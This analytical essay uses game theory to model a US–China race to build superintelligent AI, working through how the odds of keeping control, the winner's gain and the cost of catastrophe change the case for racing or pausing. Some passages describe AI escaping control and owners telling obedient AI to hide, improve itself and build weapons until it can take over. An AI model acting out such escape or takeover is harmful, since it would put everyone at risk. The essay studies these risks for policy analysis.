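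Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the fear of "trampling", in which the holder of a decisive advantage uses it to destroy another country's independence. A government that feared being trampled would put W close to 1, even if Fearon is right about its submarines.

### How large a lead would have to be

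Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether being first would be enough. They picture AI passing through numbered levels of ability. Advocates of racing seem to assume that an AI at some level will dominate any AI one level below it. Dominance may require a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15, which may be hard to open. Extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller gains, so pushing ahead takes more resources than catching up. Followers can also train their own models on answers from the leader's model, a technique called distillation.

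An intelligence explosion might open the gap anyway, if better AI kept finding better ways to train its successors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such a fast process would also make loss of control more likely, and that an AI nobody can control gives nobody a decisive advantage. They call their doubts inconclusive, but lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 in their illustrative table. That equals the payoff for mutual restraint, so racing is no longer the better choice if the rival holds back.

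A rival could also steal the leader's AI. On one five-level scale of cybersecurity, an organisation at the highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and say that reaching four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

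In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that theft and imitation would be too slow for rivals to keep up, because spies and gossiping engineers work at human speed. If AI let China make progress 100 times faster than normal, its ideas would not reach the United States 100 times faster. This is a good argument when the secrets are ideas, but a spy who copies an AI's weights gets the leader's whole AI research staff at once. The thief's progress then depends largely on its computers. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run a tenth as many copies.

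A country that catches up in AI models may also still lag in power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. But the RAND article *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that countries with equally good models can still have very different economies.

### If obedient AI spreads

If rivals do catch up, several states will have obedient AI and none will dominate the others. Some people who work on alignment fear that this would end in disaster. They expect the first AGIs to take orders, because people who run AI projects like power and because an AI that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one with good values of its own. To remain the only owner of such an AI, a government would have to sabotage every other project and keep watch for new ones. An AI only somewhat more capable than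 people might fail at this, the attempt might start a nuclear war, and many leaders would not dare to try.

Obedient AI would then spread to rival governments and perhaps to companies and individuals. Any owner could tell their AI to hide, improve itself and develop weapons until it was ready to take over. If the first to strike probably wins, each owner has a reason to strike before somebody else does, and every new owner makes the situation more dangerous. Nuclear powers have avoided nuclear war with one another, but there are only nine of them and it is usually clear who launched a missile. An owner of advanced AI might be able to attack anonymously or frame a third party.

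Critics object that if striking first wins so easily, the first owner could have stopped anyone else from getting AI. But a strike can succeed and still be bloody, so a cautious government might put it off until others could strike too. Other critics doubt that attack has so large an advantage over defence, except perhaps in biology. They suggest that a balance of power could hold, with 99 owners uniting against the hundredth, or that AI advisers could be good enough to find a bargain that all sides prefer to war. Nobody can settle this dispute yet, because it depends on weapons that do not exist.

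The spread of obedient AI could lower W, the winner's advantage, to nearly 0. Finishing first would bring only a short period of superiority, so a government would have little reason to hurry. The outcome could still be terrible if a war between owners ruined both. W would be small because both had lost, and C would not include the harm because it covers only AI that has escaped control.

Fear of this future could also raise W. A government that expected obedient AI to spread and lead to war might decide to finish first and stop everyone else while it still could. Its gain from finishing first would then depend on what it was willing to do to its rivals.

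### Who wins when a state wins

A government that finished first and kept its lead would still have to decide who controls the AI. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in command, perhaps a single company, the head of the project or part of the security services, would dominate their fellow citizens too. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on these people's goodwill and competence. A race makes this worse because the public has no say in running a project that must be fast and secret.

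An American president can already order a nuclear strike alone, and no president has used that power to abolish elections. But nuclear missiles can't arrest opponents, read their letters or run a tax office, whereas an obedient AI could do all three.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a democracy could set effective limits on so much power, and suggest that the best available result might be a benevolent despot. They reach this conclusion by assuming that ASI is strong enough to overwhelm a superpower. If the lead is smaller, the people who control the AI also have less power at home, and courts and legislatures have a better chance of restraining them.

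"The state wins" is accurate if the country's institutions still decide what the AI does. Suppose instead that its president uses the AI to cancel elections and rule for life. His country dominates the world, but most of its citizens live under a ruler they can't remove, as they might have if the rival had won. W is close to 1 for the president and may be close to 0 for most citizens. The officials who decide whether to race will likely be among the few who would control the AI, so they may have a stronger reason to race than the people they represent.

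## How doubt about control discounts the prize

The officials who stand to gain most from winning a race may still be unsure whether they would control the resulting AI. The payoffs that Roussel and colleagues use (1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C for a catastrophe) show how much this doubt reduces the prize. The calculation below is not theirs, and it simplifies their model by assuming that both rivals are equally likely to keep control of what they build.

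### The value of being first

Suppose a state finishes first. With probability c, its AI stays under control and the state gets 1. With probability 1 − c, the AI escapes and the state gets −C. On average, finishing first is worth

c − (1 − c)C.

Now suppose an equally careful rival finishes first. With probability c, the rival's AI stays under control and the state gets 1 − W. With probability 1 − c, the AI escapes and the state gets −C again, because an escaped AI threatens everyone. On average, finishing second is worth

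c(1 − W) − (1 − c)C.

The risk of catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Finishing first is better than finishing second by

cW.

Doubt about control therefore reduces the winner's advantage in proportion. These are the figures if W is 0.7 and C is 3:

| Control probability (c) | Finishing first | Finishing second | Advantage of being first (cW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
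| 90% | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 0.00 | −0.53 | 0.53 |
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.35 | 0.35 |
| 0% | −3.00 | −3.00 | 0.00 |

If better alignment methods raise c from 50% to 90%, the advantage of being first rises from 0.35 to 0.63. The state's incentive to be first almost doubles, even though the AI is no more capable and the rival is no more hostile.

C, the size of the catastrophe, does not appear in cW, so it makes no difference to this advantage. The advantage would be the same if an uncontrolled AI did nothing, because its owner would still gain no lead. The catastrophe matters when a state asks whether anyone should build the AI at all.

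Some dangers would hurt both sides without reducing the prize. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, and it assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI. The country that builds it gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose the same fixed amount because of the added danger, so the gap between their payoffs is A − B however large the loss is. This suits a danger such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, which could kill many people in both countries and still leave the winner with its lead. It suits loss of control less well, because a winner whose AI has escaped has no lead left. Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that risk and reward are independent, and they accept that linking the two could change what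 the countries do.

The prize could also be worth less than cW. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race stops once one side has ASI, but note that the loser might still build its own. Suppose it does, and its AI is as likely to escape as the winner's. The winner then keeps its prize only if both AIs stay under control. If the two risks are independent, the chance of that is 81% when c is 90%, and only 25% when c is 50%. The winner could avoid the second risk only by stopping the loser's project.

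### Whether to build at all

Let 0 stand for a world in which nobody builds the AI. A state that is certain to finish first then gains by building only if c − (1 − c)C is greater than 0, which means that

c > C/(1 + C).

Building the AI is worthwhile only if c is above 75% when C is 3, or above about 91% when C is 10. Below that threshold, even a state with no rival to fear does better not to build it.

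*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gets the same result from slightly different payoffs, with losing to a rival's obedient AI as bad as winning is good. This doesn't change the break-even point, because how bad it is to lose doesn't affect whether to build when nobody else will. Holding back is the better choice when the risk of catastrophe is above 10% if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, or above 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

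The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who thinks nobody can stop the race. Ash claimed that the logic of deterrence fails for AI unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. The threshold is that high only if a catastrophe is no worse than a win is good, which is an implausible assumption when the catastrophe is human extinction. But Ash also worried that a state that held back would have no way to retaliate if its rival secretly finished an obedient AI. The break-even point doesn't address this worry, because it applies only when a state is confident that nobody else will build one.

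Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races has an 85% chance of keeping control, a figure they chose from a wide range of forecasts. At that level, a state certain to win the race gains by building only if C is below about 5.7. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, while experts in an older survey put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. If the risk of losing control were 5%, the state would gain by building as long as C was below 19. At 31%, C would have to be below about 2.2. Neither figure measures the chance that a state in a race would lose control of a superintelligence, so a government could justify either building or not building by choosing which survey to cite.

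C also depends on whose losses count. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that building ASI quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. For example, a ruler who expects to live another 15 years without ASI and 150 with it would lose 15 years in a catastrophe and gain 135 from a safe win. If he cared about nothing else, he would build at any c above 10%. The post's author replied that most decision-makers in government don't consider life extension. The reader answered that they will start considering it at about the time they take extinction seriously, because both ideas follow from believing that superintelligence is possible.

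### If someone else may build it

If a rival is certain to build the AI, a state can only finish first or second, and finishing first is still better by cW. In the table, when c is 50%, finishing first is worth −1 and finishing second is worth −1.35. Both are worse than a world without the AI, but because that world is no longer possible, the state still has a reason to hurry.

As doubt grows, the reason to start therefore disappears before the reason to be first. With the table's numbers, starting stops being worthwhile once c falls to 75%, but finishing first remains better than finishing second until c reaches 0. The reason to start also shrinks faster, since a drop of ten percentage points in c lowers the value of finishing first by 0.4 but lowers its advantage over finishing second by only 0.07.

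In practice, a state will rarely be sure what its rival will do. Suppose c is 50% and the state can finish first if it builds now. Building is worth −1, while holding back is worth −1.35 if the rival builds and 0 if the rival doesn't. Building is then better only if the state thinks its rival is more than about 74% likely to build.

Katzke and Futerman give a similar example with simpler numbers. The United States is about to develop ASI and is 90% confident that it can control it. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which would either escape control or give China a decisive military advantage. They count these two outcomes as equally bad, because a state that cares above all about survival treats being at an enemy's mercy as the worst possible outcome. Building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back, so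 the United States builds even though it accepts a 10% chance of ending human life.

The United States would hold back if c, the chance that it keeps control of its own AI, fell below 80%, because the chance of losing control would then exceed the 20% chance that China builds an ASI. A change in its estimate of what China will do can also reverse the choice. At a c of 90%, the United States would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese ASI at 5%, but it would build if a spy's report raised that estimate to 20%, even though nothing about its own AI had changed. If it put the chance at 50%, it would build at any c above 50%. If it put the chance at 90%, it would build even an AI that had only a 15% chance of staying under control.

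The example leaves out the benefits of a safe win, which would be another reason to build. It also treats the 20% as fixed. If China were planning to build only because it feared an American ASI, clear evidence that the United States had stopped would lower that figure and make holding back look better.

### A race nobody can win

Some people think c is so low that there is no prize to discount. Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, argues against what Dario Amodei called an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, deny its adversaries chips and use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also offer to share the benefits with countries that joined the coalition. Tegmark objects that China would almost certainly respond by doing the same, and that both sides would then neglect safety to get ahead.

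Tegmark, an MIT researcher, distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. Much of the work on alignment, he says, trains models not to say harmful things, which is like training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. The first AGI will probably combine a language model with memory, software tools and other systems, and research on controlling such combinations has barely begun.

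Finishing first is no better than finishing second only if c is close to 0. But a race can leave everyone worse off at a much higher c. In the table, the winner does worse than if nobody had built the AI whenever c is below 75%. At 50%, the winner is better off than the loser, as in an arms race, but both are worse off than if nobody had built it.

Supporters of the entente accept, as Tegmark acknowledges, that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but they predict that they will keep control of theirs. His argument therefore depends on an estimate of c, which he bases on his knowledge of safety research in 2024. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

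He also thinks that a company with such a plan would have no good reason to keep it secret. A company that loses the race is better off if the winner controls its AGI than if machines take over the Earth, and the same is true of states. In the table, raising the winner's c from 50% to 90% improves the loser's result from −1.35 to −0.03. Rivals who both believe that AI might escape therefore have a common interest in making it controllable, whoever finishes first. But the same improvement raises the value of finishing first from −1 to 0.6, so a rival that had a good reason not to build now gains by building. A state that shared its control methods would therefore make its rival's AI less dangerous, but would also give the rival more reason to build it.

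The other common interest is that nobody builds AGI until control is good enough. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate over time to a model of the race, and suggests they could create conditions for cooperation. Tegmark proposes that each country set national safety standards for its own sake, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Under his proposal, companies could sell "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them achieve specific goals, but AGI would have to wait until its makers could give a numerical guarantee of safety. He compares this with the rules for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001% per hour.

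Tegmark thinks that AGI would for now add little to what tool AI can do. If he is right, a world without AGI is worth more than 0 on a scale where a safe win is 1, and a state needs more confidence in its control before it gains by building AGI. If a world with only tool AI is worth 0.5 and C is 3, the break-even value of c rises from 75% to 87.5%. A government that expects its country to decline without AGI might instead value waiting at less than 0. If it values waiting at −1, the break-even value falls to 50%.

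### If defeat is as bad as extinction

Leaders who consider defeat as bad as extinction have much less reason to hold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that risking nuclear war was better than losing to the Soviet Union. They warn that officials in an AI race might similarly accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. If several powers took that risk, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

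The scholar Nathan Sears has argued that states which put their survival first should treat a threat to all humanity as a threat to themselves, since no nation can outlive humanity. Katzke and Futerman accept this but say it doesn't follow that such states will remove the threat. A state may think that removing it would expose the state to a more likely threat to its own survival, as the United States does in the 90% example.

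The scale that Roussel and colleagues use can't represent this fear. W can't be more than 1, so the worst that a safe loser can get is 0, the same as in a world without the AI. A government that expected to be conquered would rate defeat far lower. If it rated defeat as low as catastrophe, finishing second would be worth −C whether or not the rival kept control, and finishing first would be better by c(1 + C). Doubt about control would still reduce this advantage in proportion to c, but the advantage would be much larger to begin with. If C is 3 and c is 50%, being first is worth 2 more than being second, compared with at most 0.5 more on the original scale. The states would also lose their common interest in control, because a state that expected the same ruin from a rival's obedient AI as from an escaped one would gain nothing by helping the rival keep control.

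A version of Katzke and Futerman's example shows how much depends on this ranking. Suppose China would be as likely as the United States to keep control of an ASI. The table gives the value of c above which the United States would build one, depending on how bad it thinks defeat would be.

| Chance that China builds if the United States holds back | Defeat as bad as extinction | Defeat half as bad | Defeat a tenth as bad |
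|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 20% | 80% | 89% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 53% |

In the original case, with a c of 90% and a 20% chance that China builds, the United States builds only if it thinks defeat is at least about 44% as bad as extinction. How it ranks defeat against extinction matters less when the rival is nearly certain to build. In the bottom row, even a government that thought extinction ten times worse than defeat would build at a c of 53%.

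A reader of Tegmark's essay thought this comparison was the real point in dispute. The reader guessed that Amodei, who had put the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 25%, would put the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. If the two outcomes are equally bad, these figures favour racing even at the top of the range for catastrophe. But someone who thinks extinction is several times worse could prefer to wait, given the same figures.

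The physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the Manhattan Project, took the opposite view to the slogan. Some of the project's scientists had feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take a chance on ending mankind. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, he set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead. In the break-even formula, his limit implies a C of more than 300,000. Hendrycks and colleagues, who would like governments to stay close to this standard, place the episode after Germany's defeat. If so, the United States stood to lose little by being cautious, because it no longer had a rival close to building a bomb. A government in a close race would stand to lose much more by being equally cautious.

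Leaders may also have more to lose from defeat than their citizens do. A ruler whom the victors would imprison or execute might see little difference between defeat and extinction, while most of the population would survive defeat. Survivors can also regain their independence, as the countries of Eastern Europe did after four decades of Soviet domination. Defeat by a state with an obedient superintelligence might be harder to reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could keep a totalitarian regime in power indefinitely. The regime would need AI it could depend on, so better control could make defeat worse as well as victory more valuable.

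## Which situation rivals face as control improves

Whether a state races depends on what it expects its rival to do as well as on how much it could gain by winning. In a trust dilemma, two governments that each stand to gain cW by finishing first can still both hold back if each is confident that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race even if it knew that the other had stopped, so an agreement to hold back would need penalties heavy enough to outweigh the gain from breaking it. Several models of the AI race imply that better control can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but they differ on how much improvement that would take.

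### A model of racing and pausing

Roussel and colleagues built their model to test the objection that pausing work on superintelligence would be against a state's own interest. Their paper is a preprint from May 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. The value of c, which Roussel and colleagues write as s, for safety, is 85% for a state that races and 100% for a state that pauses. The payoffs are again 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C for a catastrophe.

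In this model, if both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, and does so safely. If the rivals are equal, each has an even chance of building it, so when the winner takes all (W = 1), a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each.

A contest function, which is a formula that turns the two sides' strengths into chances of victory, determines who wins. If both states make the same choice, the state that is ahead wins with probability

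1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Here Δ is the gap in capability, which combines factors such as computing power, research progress and GDP. σ is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. With no gap, each side has a 50% chance of winning. With a gap of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the leader has an 88% chance. If the uncertainty is 1, the same gap gives the leader only a 55% chance, because nobody knows whether its advantages are the ones that matter.

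A state that races while its rival pauses gets a head start equal to the safety it gives up, 1 − s, which the formula adds to its capability. When s is 0.85, the head start is 0.15. Between equal rivals, with an uncertainty of 0.1, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If both race, the head starts cancel out and each has a 50% chance of winning, but the winner now has a 15% chance of losing control.

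### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds" that differ in which choices are stable. The numbers below come from setting W = 1, s = 0.85 and an uncertainty of 0.1 in their formulas.

In *safe harmony*, each state does better by pausing, whether or not the other does. For equal rivals, this requires C to be above about 8.9. A state that thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good prefers to pause even if its rival races. Its chance of winning is then only 18%, but racing would mean adding a careless project of its own.

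The world of *trust* is a trust dilemma. Equal rivals are in it when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9.

In *Preemption*, a race is the only stable outcome. Equal rivals are in this situation when C is below 1.6, and they face a prisoner's dilemma. Unequal rivals can be in it even if only the weaker one would race regardless of what the other does. Suppose C is 2 and the gap is 0.1, which gives the leader a 73% chance of winning an even contest. The leader would pause if the other state did, but the other state would race in either case. The leader knows this, so it races too.

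*Subversion* arises only when the gap is wider. If the gap is 0.2 and C is 3, the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both pause. It does better to pause whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway and racing would only add danger. The state that is behind can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, and that gain is worth the risk to it.

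Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is easier to sustain when rivals gain less by winning or when the technology is more uncertain. If W is lowered to 0.7, equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause when C is above about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Raising the uncertainty to 0.2 has much the same effect, because a sprint is then less likely to bring victory.

### Equal rivals with better control

Suppose two equal rivals think losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good, and better methods raise a racer's chance of keeping control from 85% to 98%. Roussel and colleagues don't work through this case, but the payoffs follow from their formulas.

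| A racer's control, with W = 1, C = 3 and uncertainty 0.1 | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 98%, with a smaller head start (as in the paper) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 98%, with the original head start | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

At 85%, the rivals face a trust dilemma. If its rival pauses, a state gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.33 by racing, but if its rival races, it does better by racing. At 98%, racing is better whatever the rival does, even with the smaller head start. Both states would still prefer a mutual pause, worth 0.50, to a race worth 0.43, but each now has a reason to break the pause. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, although C, W and the balance of strength have not changed.

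As control improves, a state gradually needs more confidence that its rival will pause before pausing becomes its better choice. The threshold is about 48% at 85% control, 62% at 90%, and 95% at 95%. Slightly above that level of control, a state does better not to pause even if it is certain that its rival will. Long before the situation formally becomes a prisoner's dilemma, pausing requires more confidence than rival governments usually have in each other.

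With the smaller head start, however, the temptation to race is tiny at 98%. Racing against a state that has paused is worth 0.506, compared with 0.500 for pausing. Even a mild penalty, such as the loss of a trade agreement, could outweigh that difference.

The result also depends on C. At 85% control, a mutual pause can hold if C is above about 1.6, and pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is above about 8.9. At 98%, these thresholds are about 3.5 and 4.4. Trust matters only between the two thresholds, so better control narrows this range. If C is 3 or 6, trust matters at 85% control. At 98%, if C is 3, the rivals race, and if C is 6, each prefers to pause even if the other doesn't. As control approaches 100%, both thresholds approach 4, so in this example better control leads rivals to race if they put C below 4 and to pause if they put it above.

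Safer AI makes racing less tempting in that last case because a racer at 98% control gets a head start of only 0.02. This raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, and a state that fears a catastrophe enough will not take even a 2% risk for so little. The result holds only for close rivals. If the gap is 0.2, a state that is behind will race against a cautious leader when C is below about 3.6 at 85% control, and when C is below about 7 at 98%. So if C is 6, improving control from 85% to 98% would discourage two equal rivals from racing but lead a weaker rival to race.

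### Whether a safer race is a slower one

Roussel and colleagues tie the speed a state gains by racing to the safety it gives up. This makes sense if safety comes from caution. A laboratory that spends three extra months testing its AI before training the next one is both safer and slower.

Safety can also improve through a discovery. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make AI systems reliably obedient that takes no extra time to apply. A racing state can then use it without losing any of its head start. If the head start stays at 0.15 while control rises to 98%, equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause only if C is above about 18, and pausing is best whatever the rival does only if C is above about 84. In the table, racing against a paused rival is now worth 0.75 instead of 0.51, and a state that pauses while its rival races gets 0.13. The temptation to race is no longer slight, and C =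 6 would be far too low to remove it.

| A racer's control (W = 1, uncertainty 0.1, equal rivals) | Mutual pause can hold if C is above | Pausing is always best if C is above | Mutual pause can hold, with a constant head start | Pausing is always best, with a constant head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32 |
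| 98% | 3.5 | 4.4 | 18 | 84 |

A constant head start probably exaggerates the effect. If a discovery solves most of the control problem, a state should need less time to solve the rest, and so should fall less far behind if it pauses to do so. How much less depends on what is left. The remaining 2% might be a list of known faults that engineers can fix in a few weeks, or a doubt that nobody knows how to remove, in which case a cautious state could wait for years while its rival went ahead. Most discoveries probably fall between the two halves of the table. In both halves, the rivals end up in a prisoner's dilemma at C = 3.

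A state might also pause for a while and then race. Roussel and colleagues suggest that in a version of the model with many moves, a state would pause until the extra safety was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival. Progress on control would end the pause sooner.

### What people think they know about C

Governments act according to how bad they believe losing control of AI would be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about it is growing. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year, 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and a few days later 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems. By May 2024, ten countries and the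 European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

This is decent evidence that people became more worried, but much of it is from 2023 and 2024, and policy has not moved in one direction since. For example, President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The evidence also doesn't separate C from c. A person who tells a pollster that AI threatens humanity may mean that a disaster would be terrible or that one is likely. A breakthrough in control could leave the first belief intact, but it would presumably reduce the fear that a disaster is likely, along with any restraint based on that fear.

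### If states want only to be safe

Katzke and Futerman expect restraint to be far more robust. In their trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, while racing when the other holds back is worth only 2, because a state that races has to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and preserve its own democracy.

Reliable control would remove only one of these three obstacles. If a state racing alone had an independent 50% chance of overcoming each, it would succeed one time in eight. With perfect control it would succeed one time in four, so a government that valued its safety would still prefer mutual restraint. War might also become harder to avoid, since a rival has more to fear from an AI that its developer can control.

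But the case for restraint can weaken without disappearing. With the original payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 1/9. If better control and a calmer rival raised the value of racing alone from 2 to 8, and nothing else changed, that chance would have to be above 1/3. At a value of 9, it would have to be above 1/2. Above 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

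Whether racing alone could ever be worth more than 10 depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek survival and security rather than expansion or dominance. Such a state has little to gain from beating a rival that has stopped, because it is already safe. Even with perfect control, it would not break a pause that it trusted its rival to keep. It would race only if it feared that the rival would, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

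This assumption is generous to governments. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei's hope that a coalition of democracies could achieve an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the dominance the United States enjoyed after the Soviet Union collapsed. They use it to show why China and Russia would feel threatened, but it also shows that some advocates of racing want more than security. A government with that ambition could well prefer a lone victory with a reliable AI to a mutual pause. Neither ambitious states nor merely frightened ones want an AI that might destroy them, so the difference between them would become visible only as control improved.

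The distinction affects what a treaty would need. In a trust dilemma, Katzke and Futerman explain, inspectors can make an agreement work without changing anyone's payoffs, since each side only needs to know that the other is complying. They think such inspection is feasible for superintelligence because training it would require huge data centres that satellites could see. In a prisoner's dilemma, perfect inspection would only let a government learn promptly that its rival had cheated. The treaty would also have to leave a cheater worse off than if it had complied, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs that much when a state's survival is at stake.

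Inspection might become harder as well. Some political scientists argue that states can control a weapon more easily if it looks different from civilian technology and is not woven into the economy. Superintelligence fits that description only until someone builds it, and the systems just short of it may not fit. As AI becomes more dependable, businesses and armies will put it to more uses, so inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden project from many permitted ones.

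### When loss of control is one danger among several

The tipping point is easy to see in a model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND. If both countries choose the same pace, steady or accelerated, each has an even chance of building AGI. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to x, which is less than 50%. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A and B are again the values of coming first and second. Both countries also bear a shared cost if either accelerates. They face a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the shared cost, and a trust dilemma (which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game) if it is smaller.

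Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and a steady country has a 30% chance of being first against one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, a gain of 0.2 × 60, or 12. If the shared cost is 15, a country with a steady rival gets 70 by staying steady and 67 by accelerating, so it stays steady. If better control cuts the cost to 9, accelerating brings 73 and the agreement breaks down.

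How far control can cut the cost depends on how much of it comes from loss of control. Abraham and colleagues also include instability between great powers and people misusing AI to make weapons. If loss of control made up 6 of the 15, removing it would leave 9, and a race would start. If it made up only 2, the remaining 13 would still deter a race. An AI that reliably obeys its owner would do little to reassure a government that worries mainly about terrorists with AI-designed viruses.

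The model probably still understates the effect of control, because Abraham and colleagues treat risk and reward as independent. A winner that can rely on its AI gets more out of it. If control also raised the value of being first from 100 to 120, the gain from accelerating would be 16, and even the original cost of 15 would no longer prevent a race.

Their countries can never reach safe harmony, because one country accelerating is enough to cause all of the shared harm, and its rival can then follow without adding to it. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, however, a state that races adds to the danger even when its rival is already racing, because it might be the one to win. A state that fears the danger enough can therefore refuse to race even when its rival does.

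Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. More likely, one of them will solve control first, and that can be enough to start a race. Suppose that in the example above only one country has the better methods, so the shared cost is 9 if it accelerates alone and 15 whenever the other country accelerates. The country with the better methods now gains by accelerating, whatever the other does. The other country would otherwise have stayed steady, but it now gets 49 if it is left behind and 55 if it accelerates too, so it accelerates with its less reliable AI.

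Restraint is easier to sustain in a long race. In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace again in each round and earn some return from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. With a shared cost of 9, the gain from accelerating alone exceeds the cost by 3. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the steady pace needs to earn only about 0.33 more per round than accelerating alone for restraint to hold. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 3 more. Countries may therefore react calmly to better control while AGI seems distant and sharply when it seems close. However, accelerating alone could earn more than the steady pace, since a country that pulls ahead would normally expect higher returns from its AI.

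### When the AI is controllable from the start

Root, also at RAND, adds loss of control last. He starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each sabotages the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, as well as repeated choices and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes cumulative risks, such as misalignment, misuse and the spread of AI to others.

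Root in effect assumes reliable control, because a wonder weapon is useful only to a state that can direct it. Solving control would remove one of the risks that might lead the two countries to cooperate, though misuse and proliferation would remain, as they do for Abraham and colleagues. The two RAND papers disagree about the effect of repeated choices. Abraham and colleagues think repetition can help countries hold back, because each can punish the other later, while Root thinks it increases the pressure to race. Which is right for AI may depend on whether a country that falls behind in one round could still punish the other in the next.

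### If a pause means that nobody builds

Katja Grace, a researcher who has long questioned the idea that AI development is an arms race, argues that going fast is not clearly good for a state even from a selfish point of view. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) responds to the objection that everyone involved is visibly racing. Cities might also race to bring a wooden horse inside their walls, but the winner would be glad of it only if there were no soldiers inside. Reliable control would be like searching the horse first, so it would make winning the race more clearly worthwhile.

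The post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (August 2026) models a similar idea. If both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence and each gets 0. If one side builds, it either wins or loses control. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI matters. The post's title is true only if the chance of losing control is high enough. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a win is good, the race is a trust dilemma when that chance is above 10% and a prisoner's dilemma when it is below. As evidence for its view, the post cites Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the danger from AI at 10% or more. If a breakthrough persuaded them to say 5%, the same reasoning would make the race a prisoner's dilemma and the title false.

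In the post's main case, losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good. The post also considers a milder defeat, which leads to a situation that the models by Roussel and colleagues and by Abraham and colleagues leave out. In the table, a win is worth 1, a defeat −0.5 and a catastrophe −9.

| Chance of keeping control | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Situation |
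|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0 | −0.50 | −1.78 | −1.14 | Trust dilemma |
| 95% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.93 | −0.21 | Prisoner's dilemma |
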